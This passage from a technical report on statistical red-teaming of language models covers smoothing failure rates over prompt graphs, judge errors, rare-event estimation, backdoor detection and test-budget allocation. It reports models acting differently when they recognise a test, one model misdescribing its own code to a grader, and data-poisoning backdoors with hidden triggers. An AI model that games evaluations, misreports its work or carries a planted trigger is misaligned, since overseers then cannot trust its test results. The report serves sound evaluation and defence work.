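| 5,000 | 2 | 49% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 25% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 300 | 13% | 87% |

The estimates depend on the share of the pool the team has tested. Untested prompts make the estimates worse because they add links between the groups without adding results. Noise flattens the estimates further. If one edge counts as much as five probes (r = 5), 300 single probes in the pool of 5,000 give estimates of about 49% and 51%. A larger prior scale s would reduce this extra flattening.

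*Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With one labelled image for each of the ten digits, the plain Laplacian method classified 16.1% correctly, not much better than guessing. Copying the label of the nearest labelled image in the graph gave 55.8%. With 16 labels per digit, the Laplacian method reached about 95%.

Most of the error came from a constant shift in the scores. When Calder and colleagues subtracted the constant from each digit's score, accuracy with one label per digit rose from 16% to 85.9%. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of prompts, so a flat estimate may still rank them well even when its failure rates are meaningless.

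*Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) works out how many labels are enough. Let β be the share of items with labels and ℓ the connection distance as a fraction of the pool's width. A random walk takes about 1/β steps to reach a label, travelling a distance of about ℓ/√β. The estimate is a local average only if this distance is small, which requires β to be much larger than ℓ². If β is much smaller than ℓ², the estimate degenerates.

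Embeddings may make this condition hard to meet. If neighbours typically have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and random pairs 0.2, their distances are 0.77 and 1.26. Taking the ratio of these distances as ℓ gives ℓ² = 0.37, so the team would need results for well over a third of the pool. The theorem describes a limit and omits constants, so this figure is only a warning.

### Repairs

One repair is to penalise roughness more heavily by raising the Laplacian to a higher power. Nadler and colleagues suggest a power of (d + 1)/2, where d is the data's intrinsic dimension, which is usually unknown. In the Matérn family, a higher power corresponds to a larger ν, so choosing ν = 1 keeps the rough patterns needed for isolated failures but leaves the estimate open to this degeneracy. *Large Data and Zero Noise Limits of Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Dunlop, Slepčev and colleagues,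 2018) gives conditions on the power under which the Bayesian version has a sensible limit. But a high power isn't always enough, and *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) shows that spikes can still form if the connection distance shrinks too slowly.

Higher powers of the Laplacian can also produce impossible failure rates. In the four-prompt chain, suppose A has a rate of 0 and B has a rate of 0.6. The plain Laplacian estimates 0.6 for both C and D. The squared Laplacian estimates 1.0 for C and 1.2 for D because it continues the upward trend.

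Another option is to keep the Laplacian but raise the differences in the smoothness energy to a power p instead of squaring them. According to *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2016), the estimate degenerates whenever p is at most d, and p = d + 1 is a prudent choice. The prior is then no longer Gaussian, so the exact formulas for the estimates and error bars don't apply.

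*Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018) instead gives edges more weight near labelled items, which penalizes narrow spikes. The paper proves that its estimates approach the labels smoothly as the pool grows.

Poisson learning treats each label as a source that spreads through the graph. It solves

Lu = b,

where b equals the label minus the average label at labelled items and zero elsewhere. This removes the constant shift, and with one label per digit it classified 90.2% of the images correctly. The solution is a set of scores that average zero when weighted by degree, so a red team could use them to rank prompts but would have to convert them into failure rates. The method also can't make up for a poor graph. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, it got 40.7% right with one label per class. The plain Laplacian got 10.4%.

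### Can the probes reveal a wrong prior?

Without some limit on roughness, results from neighbouring prompts can't narrow the confidence interval for an untested prompt. Suppose the untested prompt could have any failure rate, whatever its neighbours' rates. The team's results are then equally likely whether that prompt always fails or never does. A 95% confidence interval that is valid in both cases must include 0 at least 95% of the time and 1 at least 95% of the time, so it must include both at least 90% of the time.

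A known limit on roughness would allow a shorter interval, but Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that estimating the limit from the results doesn't work in general. Low studied confidence intervals for the height of an unknown probability density at one point. If the intervals must be valid for every density whose kth derivative stays within a given bound, their average length can't shrink faster than n^(−k/(2k+1)), where n is the number of observations, even if the true density is much smoother than the bound requires. With k = 1, halving the length takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Low notes that the same analysis applies to noisy measurements of a function.

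An estimate can adapt to unknown smoothness, but the team may have no valid way to say how accurate it is. Tuning the prior scale s can therefore improve a map without making its error bars trustworthy.

Extra assumptions can make adaptive intervals possible. Low points out that they exist for some functions that only rise or only fall. A red team might be able to use this if it could order prompts by how hard they push the model and was confident that failure rates only rise as prompts push harder.

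Another possible assumption is self-similarity, roughly that a function's roughness at coarse scales indicates its roughness at finer ones. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) shows that adaptive bands have to exclude some functions completely. According to *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (2018), the user must also specify how self-similar the function is, and the bands depend on that choice however much data there is. For prompts, assuming self-similarity would mean assuming that a region that looks smooth contains no isolated failures, which is what the team wanted to test.

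A search can tolerate a slightly wrong prior more easily than a confidence interval can. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true values differ by at most η, at every point, from some function that fits the kernel. If the team knows η, it can widen its confidence limits by

(η√t / √λ) × posterior standard deviation

after t probes, where λ is the noise variance in the model. For a prompt that has received all t probes, the standard deviation is about √(λ/t), so the extra width is about η and doesn't shrink with more probes. The regret bound gains a term of order ηT√γ, where γ measures how much T probes can reveal about the function. Bogunovic and Krause show that some loss of order ηT is unavoidable in general.

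They also give an algorithm that achieves the same rate without knowing η. Like SpectralEliminator, it works in phases and ends each phase by dropping the options that look worse than the best. Its confidence limits may be invalid, so it can drop the best option, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. This is consistent with Low's result, because the algorithm adapts its search without providing valid error bars.

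However, η is the largest error at any prompt, not a typical one. If the kernel allows only nearly constant functions, a single prompt that always fails among others that never fail makes η about 0.5. Over 300 probes, ηT is then about 150, which makes the guarantee useless.

Held-out probes, which the team doesn't use to fit the map, can show whether the map is accurate on average. For each held-out result, the team compares the squared error of the map's estimate with the squared error of a single overall average. If the prompt's true failure rate is p, the randomness of the result adds p(1 − p) to both errors in expectation, so it cancels out of the expected difference. Suppose 90% of prompts fail at a rate of 2.5% and the other 10% at 52.5%. A perfect map should then beat the overall average by about 2.5 standard errors on 300 held-out probes. If the rates are 6.4% and 17.3% instead, the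 team needs about 2,000 held-out probes to expect a perfect map to win by two standard errors.

Large errors in the average are much easier to catch. ProEval's estimate for Gemma on school maths problems was off by 29.8 points, and a few dozen random probes would probably have revealed the error.

Theory also supports checking the whole map of failure rates instead of individual estimates. *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets* (Robins and van der Vaart, 2006) constructs valid confidence regions for an entire function around any adaptive estimate, although their size adapts only within limits. Even so, a map that is accurate overall can be badly wrong about a few prompts.

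### Errors that neighbours share

Smoothing reduces random errors because they partly cancel across neighbours, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the neighbours share. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of safe answers about medicines, and the model never fails on a group of 50 linked prompts on that subject. With ten probes per prompt, each prompt's estimate has a standard error of 9.5 points. Pooling the group gives an estimate of about 10% with a standard error of only 1.3 points, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

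Judges do make many mistakes. The AIR-Bench judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. The precision and recall that Broadwater and Broadwater report imply that it flagged 17 of the 104 responses the human considered safe and missed 23 of the 96 failures. These error rates can't apply to the main experiment. A judge that flagged 16% of safe responses would give every model a measured failure rate of at least 16%, even one that never failed, but the measured rates were 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma. The 200 responses must have been harder to judge or different in some other way, so they can't be used to correct the main results.

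A judge's bias can also make failures look smoother than they are. If the judge is too strict about one subject, prompts on that subject will seem to fail together, and this will look like evidence for the graph in a permutation test. Some of the lift from counting failing neighbours on AIR-Bench could come from this bias, since the same judge labelled both the neighbours and the prompts they helped to predict. Richardson found something similar on one of the eight graphs, where 60% of the apparent agreement between neighbours' errors disappeared after correcting for the average error. Measuring the bias requires human reviewers to check random samples of responses from different parts of the graph.

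People can be wrong too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The author skimmed them and at first thought the grader had made mistakes, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

Every probe in a pool can also share a bias if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the same post, peralice used a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The results, which peralice describes as very tentative, come from one task and one added line, which peralice chose as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier post. But if the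 same effect applied to a team's whole pool, the team would measure 7% where the rate without the cue was 34%, and more probes would only narrow the error bar around 7%.

Anthropic's audits suggest that test awareness often affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal state concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so a team can't use the 43% to adjust a failure rate.

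OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the evidence of evaluation awareness. A similarity graph can't correct for evaluation awareness, because every result it smooths comes from a test. Running the same prompts with and without a cue, as peralice did, can at least measure its effect.

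## What happens when failures are rare and isolated?

In the chain of four prompts, the team knew that A fails 0% of the time and D 60%, and it had never tested B or C. The smoothness prior gave estimates of 20% for B and 40% for C. Now suppose that C does fail 40% of the time, but B fails 90%. The estimate for B is still 20%, because the team has no new results. The smoothness energy of the true rates, however, is

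0.9² + (0.4 − 0.9)² + (0.6 − 0.4)² = 1.10,

compared with 0.12 for the estimates. With s = 0.3, the 95% interval for B ends at 68%, so it excludes the true rate.

Testing B would correct the error, but slowly. With s = 0.2 and r = 5, one failure raises B's estimate from 20% to 29%, and about eight probes are needed to move the estimate halfway to the true rate.

### The energy of an isolated failure

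An isolated failure is a prompt with a high failure rate whose neighbours have rates near zero. Suppose every prompt has k edges of weight one, and a single prompt fails at rate h while the others never fail. Each of its edges adds h² to the energy, so the total is

k h².

A single failing prompt with 20 edges and a failure rate of 90% has an energy of 16.2. A group of 50 prompts that all fail 90% of the time has an energy of only 8.1 if 1% of their edges lead out of the group, because only those ten edges add energy. The prior therefore makes 50 failing prompts in one group more probable than one failing prompt on its own.

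Safe neighbours keep the estimate low even after the team has found the failure. If the team knows that all 20 neighbours never fail, and the prompt has failed every one of its n probes, its estimated failure rate (ignoring ε) is

(n/r) / (20 + n/r).

With r = 5, the estimated failure rate is 1% after one failure and 5% after five failures in five probes. In the second case, the 95% interval ends at about 13%, but the five results alone rule out any rate below 55% at the same confidence level. A larger prior scale s would reduce the neighbours' influence on the estimate, but also the pooling that makes the prior useful elsewhere.

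### What the bandit guarantee still allows

The regret bound for SpectralUCB depends on C, an upper limit on the roughness of the failure rates. Kocák and colleagues assume that the weights on the rough patterns are small. An isolated failure badly violates this assumption. If only one prompt fails in the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts in 20 groups, 98% of the squared size of the failure rates is on the roughest patterns.

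If that prompt fails 90% of the time and the others never fail, C must be at least 0.9 × √(49 + 0.1), or 6.3. For 300 probes, this raises the regret bound from about 4,200 (with C = 0) to about 7,300. A search that never probes the failing prompt has a regret of only 300 × 0.9 = 270, so the guarantee holds even if the search misses the failure.

Weaker edges would make C smaller, but the guarantee would still not be useful. Dividing every edge weight by 50 reduces C to 0.94 but raises the effective dimension from 20 to 55 and the bound to about 11,300.

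### The counting argument

Suppose one prompt in a pool of 5,000 always fails, the rest never do, and its neighbours' results don't help locate it. A team that probes 300 different prompts at random has a 300/5,000, or 6%, chance of including the failing one. With ten such prompts scattered through the pool, the chance of finding at least one is about 46%.

No other rule for choosing prompts does better on average over the failure's possible locations. Every result is a pass until the search reaches the failing prompt, so a deterministic rule tests the same prompts in the same order up to that point, wherever the failure is. A list of 300 prompts has a 6% chance of including a randomly placed failure. A randomised rule picks one of these lists at random, so its chance is also 6%.

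The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure when the team probes each selected prompt once.

| Isolated failures in the pool | 300 probes, prompts always fail | 300 probes, prompts fail 10% of the time | 2,500 probes, prompts always fail | 2,500 probes, prompts fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.6% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 46% | 6% | 99.9% | 40% |
| 50 | 96% | 26% | over 99.9% | 92% |

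Repeating probes on the same prompts doesn't help when failures are rare and isolated. If one prompt fails 10% of the time, probing 30 prompts ten times each has a 0.4% chance of finding it, compared with 0.6% for probing 300 prompts once each.

A search that follows the graph can do worse than random selection. In the earlier pool of 100 groups, this search used 205 of its 300 probes inside the five groups that always fail. That left 95 probes for the 4,750 prompts in the safe groups, so its chance of finding an isolated failure among them was 2%.

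*Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves a related result for searches that use a kernel. It considers functions with a single narrow bump. If the bump has width w and the space has d dimensions, the bump could be in any of about (1/w)^d places, and finding the peak requires identifying the right one. With a Matérn kernel, getting within ε of the highest value takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) probes. In ten dimensions with ν = 2.5, halving ε multiplies this lower bound by 64. So even a function that satisfies the smoothness assumption can require a very large number of probes if its bumps are narrow and the space has many dimensions.

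### Why attackers find isolated failures

Attackers try variations of a prompt, keep whatever works best and continue from there, rather than choosing prompts at random. This leads them to the highest failure rates they can reach, even when few similar prompts fail as often. They also need only one success. Suppose one variation in 10,000 gets a harmful answer. An attacker who tries 100,000 variations will find about ten that work, but a team that tests 300 random variations from the same source has a 3% chance of finding any.

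Attackers can also use prompts that aren't in the pool. The graph has no node for such a prompt, so the team can only estimate its failure rate from the prompts nearest to it. If those all passed, the estimate will be low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewriting a harmful request, even with no adversarial intent, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, then estimated how often other models would give a harmful answer. The table shows one of their examples.

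| Model | Failure rate, original wording | Failure rate, worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

This example shows the worst rewrite, so typical differences are smaller, but an attacker would also pick the worst one. Placing the smoothness prior on log-odds wouldn't solve the problem, since 0.00001% to 28% is a large jump on that scale too.

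### Are failures like the rational numbers?

Researchers noticed a similar problem in image classifiers more than a decade ago. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image, almost invisible to people, could make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) offered the possible explanation that such images are extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that almost every ordinary image has one nearby. The paper acknowledged that nobody knew how often such images occur.

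*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the analogy concrete with a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number chosen at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so a random test would find no errors. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an attacker can always find an error nearby. If a language model failed in this way, a random test would correctly estimate its average failure rate at zero but give no evidence that it resists attack.

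The paper also asks why a neural network would learn such a strange rule, but later work suggests that networks don't. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, changing every input by 0.01 in the right direction changes the output by 10. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), researchers have since shown that adversarial images form dense regions rather than isolated points.

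If failures on prompts also form regions, a search could use one failure to find others, as long as it measured similarity the right way. But the evidence from images applies only loosely to prompts, because someone can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, while the smallest change to a prompt is one character or token, and even that can change the meaning.

### Planted triggers

The clearest examples of isolated failures in language models are deliberate. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. Someone can plant a backdoor by slipping documents into the model's training data.

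In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used poisoned training documents to plant harmless test backdoors in models of different sizes. Roughly the same small number of documents worked on every size of model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean more poisoned documents for larger models because they train on more text.

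In the experiments that tested prompts with a trigger similar but not identical to the real one, the models nearly always behaved normally. This is the most important result for a similarity graph, because an embedding would probably place these prompts very close to the one with the real trigger, and the graph would connect them to it with high-weight edges. Each pass on a similar prompt would then lower the estimated failure rate for the prompt that fails.

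A team also can't expect its pool to contain the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are eight trillion possibilities. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive realistic safety training later. In some of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

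### Clusters inside the model

Failures that look isolated in text embeddings may be close together in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared activations for harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, and found that the differences formed clear clusters by type of jailbreak. This held even for attacks that append a string of characters meaningless to human readers, with a different string for each request. A graph based on these differences would link such prompts, even though a text embedding might scatter them.

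More recent evidence is mixed. *TERM* (2026) plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B for several families of jailbreak. Some families formed fairly distinct clusters, while others overlapped with each other or lay close to harmless prompts. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, and the paper presents them only as qualitative evidence. The 2024 study may have found clearer clusters because it subtracted the activations for each request without the jailbreak from those with it, which removes much of the effect of the request's topic.

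Neither study shows that a graph of activations would have smooth failure rates. Two attacks of the same type can produce similar activations even if one works and the other doesn't. A team would have to measure smoothness on the activation graph, as it would for a graph of text embeddings.

Activations can also reveal backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple linear detector that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although it was built from examples containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But both results concern recognising a trigger in a prompt the team already has.

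Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, show that the prompts around a trigger can reveal it. They take a model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and look for the largest differences in activations.

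The table shows how many standard deviations the average difference for each kind of prompt lies above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| What sets off the hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
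| A federal employee asking for a policy view | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from a play | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

In six of the eight cases, near misses scored more than three standard deviations above harmless prompts. The failure rate jumps at the trigger, but the activations already look unusual for prompts near it. A team could use this signal to choose which prompts to test next, even if every prompt so far has passed.

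The method requires access to the suspect model's activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. The set of test prompts must also include something near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 generate their set without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter but much less so when it is a random string of characters.

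### Estimating a low rate within one prompt

An isolated failure may also be less isolated than a small test suggests. Its neighbours could fail one time in 10,000, which a few probes can't distinguish from never. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 responses to each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, from five small open models. The table compares the share of requests that got at least one harmful response with the share that got a harmful response when the model answered once at temperature zero.

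| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many responses, even a very accurate judge could produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only safe responses would appear to have failed at least once. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's responses, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged response. If it was equally accurate on the other models, most of the failures for Llama 3.1 8B are real.

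Ten thousand responses per prompt is too many for most teams, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which works like active testing with weights but applies to the responses to one prompt. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) is the probability for the altered model, the estimated failure rate from k responses is

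(1/k) × sum over harmful responses of p(x)/q(x).

Suppose harmful responses have a total probability of 0.01% under the original model and 10% under the altered one, and the ratio p/q is 1/1,000 for all of them. In 500 responses from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. The estimate is 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 13% of its value. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

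The ratio varies from response to response, so the gain is smaller in practice than in this example. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests that got no harmful responses in the ordinary sample. For Olmo, that would exclude about 82% of the requests, including those with the lowest failure rates. The evidence is therefore good for rates down to roughly 0.01% and weak below that. The 0.00001% rate in the earlier example of a rewritten request is far below the range they could check.

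The method also requires the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to give every harmful response the original can. If the altered model rarely gives one kind of harmful response, a sample may contain none of that kind, and the estimate will usually be too low. Importance sampling also works on one prompt at a time. Taking 500 samples for each of 5,000 prompts would require 2.5 million responses, so a team would still have to choose which prompts to test this way.

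Nazeri and colleagues point out that estimates like these come without guarantees, and they offer a lower bound instead. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes. Their algorithm searches for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. Even if the search performs badly, the true failure rate can't be lower than this total, as long as the judge is right about the responses it flags. The bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but it can also be zero for an unsafe prompt if the search finds no harmful responses.

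### Reaching rare failures in stages

Another group of methods estimates how often rare failures occur across many prompts by working towards them in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for extremely long or repetitive responses. Its method, RareTrap, starts with random prompts and sets a cutoff that keeps only those with the most extreme responses, perhaps the top 10%. It makes small changes to these prompts, rejects any change that takes the response back below the cutoff, and then raises the cutoff. If three stages each keep 10% of the prompts and 40% of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%.

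RareTrap needs only the model's responses, and Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. But it generates prompts from random points in an artificial space, and they caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The method also depends on a form of smoothness, because it can reach a failure only if the prompts leading to it get increasingly extreme responses. It therefore can't reach a planted trigger this way if prompts that nearly match the trigger all get normal responses.

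Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a similar method on activations because searches over text often find no failures in the rarest cases and return an estimate of zero. Searching over activations avoids many of these zeros, but the estimate then depends on a fitted model of which activations real prompts produce, and an error in that model biases the estimate. They tested the method on very small transformers, estimating the probability of a particular next token when that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

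### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A team can also forecast how bad the worst prompts will be without finding them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with an assumption about the distribution of failure rates, instead of the assumption that similar prompts have similar rates. The method ignores which prompts are neighbours, so isolated failures cause no special difficulty as long as their rates fit the assumed distribution.

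They first estimate the failure rate p of every prompt in a test set and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. This means the logarithm of the worst failure rate shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst rate is about 10^(−6) in 100 prompts and 10^(−4) in 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Continuing the pattern gives the last three rows of this table.

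| Number of prompts | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

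The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So most of the forecasts are good, but some are far off, and a team has no obvious way to tell whether its own forecast is one of them.

Most of these tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute but isn't the same as the probability of a harmful answer. A smaller test sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst rate would exceed 50%.

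The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in later use. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set.

Even when test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, a small test set can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can then be far too low, because the line describes only the common kinds. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a more dangerous kind, a test set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, while a million prompts in real use would include about 1,000. This is the same counting argument as before, applied to kinds of prompt instead of single prompts.

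Schwarzer and Niekum also found the problem in real data. They took prompts labeled "toxic" from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

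One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's other behaviour. The experiments used only small models, and the training needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds.

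## How should a team divide its test budget?

A team should divide its budget among random probes, guided probes and attacks, because each can reveal failures that the others miss. Random probes estimate the average failure rate and provide a fair test of the map. Guided probes, which the team chooses with the smoothness prior, find groups of failures and show how serious they are. Attacks look for failures on prompts outside the pool.

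### A worked budget

Suppose a team has 5,000 prompts in 100 groups of 50 and can run 3,000 probes. The model fails 40% of the time on every prompt in two of the groups. It always fails on ten isolated prompts in other groups and never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is therefore 1%, but the team doesn't know any of these rates.

| Use | Probes | What it would probably find | What the team could then say |
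|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | About ten failures | The average failure rate is between 0.5% and 1.8% |
| Mapping | 1,000 | Both bad groups | These two groups fail unusually often |
| Follow-up | 500 | The failure rates of 20 prompts, to within about 19 points | These prompts fail, and roughly how often |
| Attacks | 500 | Any attack that works in at least 30% of runs | This attack works, or it succeeds in under 26% of runs |

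The team runs the mapping probes on ten prompts in each group, chosen at random from those outside the random sample. A group with a 40% failure rate then has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one failure. If all ten prompts pass, the team can conclude only that the group's average failure rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence. The bound rises to 53% if it must hold for all 100 groups at once. Neither bound assumes smoothness, but any estimate for an individual untested prompt does.

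By the counting argument, the random sample should include two of the ten isolated failures. The mapping probes should include another two, and the remaining six will probably go undetected.

The follow-up probes go to 20 suspicious prompts, 25 times each, which is in the range where Broadwater found that estimates stabilize.

For the attacks, the team picks ten harmful requests at random and gives an attack program 50 tries at rewriting each one, always building on the best version so far. One successful attack proves that a failure exists. If none of the ten runs succeeds, the 26% bound applies only to this program, with 50 tries per request, on requests like these.

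### Safer and less safe models

The best split depends on how often the model fails. In the next table, the failure rate changes but the mix of grouped and isolated failures stays the same. At a 10% failure rate, there are 20 bad groups and 100 isolated failures. At 0.1%, there are ten linked prompts that fail 40% of the time and one isolated prompt that always fails.

| Average failure rate | Random | Guided | Attacks | Failures expected in the random sample | Standard error of the average |
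|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | 50 | 1.3 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 10 | 0.31 points |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 250 | 750 | 2 | 0.07 points |

A model that fails 10% of the time probably needs more work before release, so a very precise average is of little use. It is more useful to know which groups fail and how often. With 2,000 guided probes, the team can estimate the failure rate of all 100 groups and still test 40 prompts 25 times each.

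At 0.1%, the team can't guide its probes until it finds a failure. The random sample has an 83% chance of finding a failure among the ten linked prompts and a 40% chance of including the isolated one. After a failure, the team can use 100 probes to test each of that prompt's 20 nearest neighbours five times. If the other nine linked prompts are among those neighbours, each has a 92% chance of failing at least once.

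If 2,000 random probes produce no failures, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 0.15%. At rates this low, a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would double the measured rate, so people should read every flagged response. If the judge catches only 76% of failures, as Broadwater and Broadwater found when they checked theirs against a human, the bound rises to 0.2%.

A team can also stop testing once its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends sampling once a 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of 5 percentage points, the tool skipped 59–84% of about 2,000 planned trials in three tests with right-or-wrong answers, and the final scores barely changed.

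The lowest success rate in those tests was about 5%. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, to avoid stopping before a rare event appears. For a single rate with a flat prior, it then stops after about 420 trials without a failure instead of 82. But a model that fails one time in 1,000 would still pass all 420 about two times in three, so a team testing a very safe model should set a much narrower target width.

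### Does the map predict better than a constant?

To test the map, the team records three predictions for each random prompt before probing it:

- the map's estimate;
- the average failure rate in the random probes so far;
- a nearest-neighbour average, which is (failures in the 20 nearest probes + 5 × overall failure rate) / 25.

The last formula adds five imaginary probes at the overall rate, so that it never predicts exactly zero.

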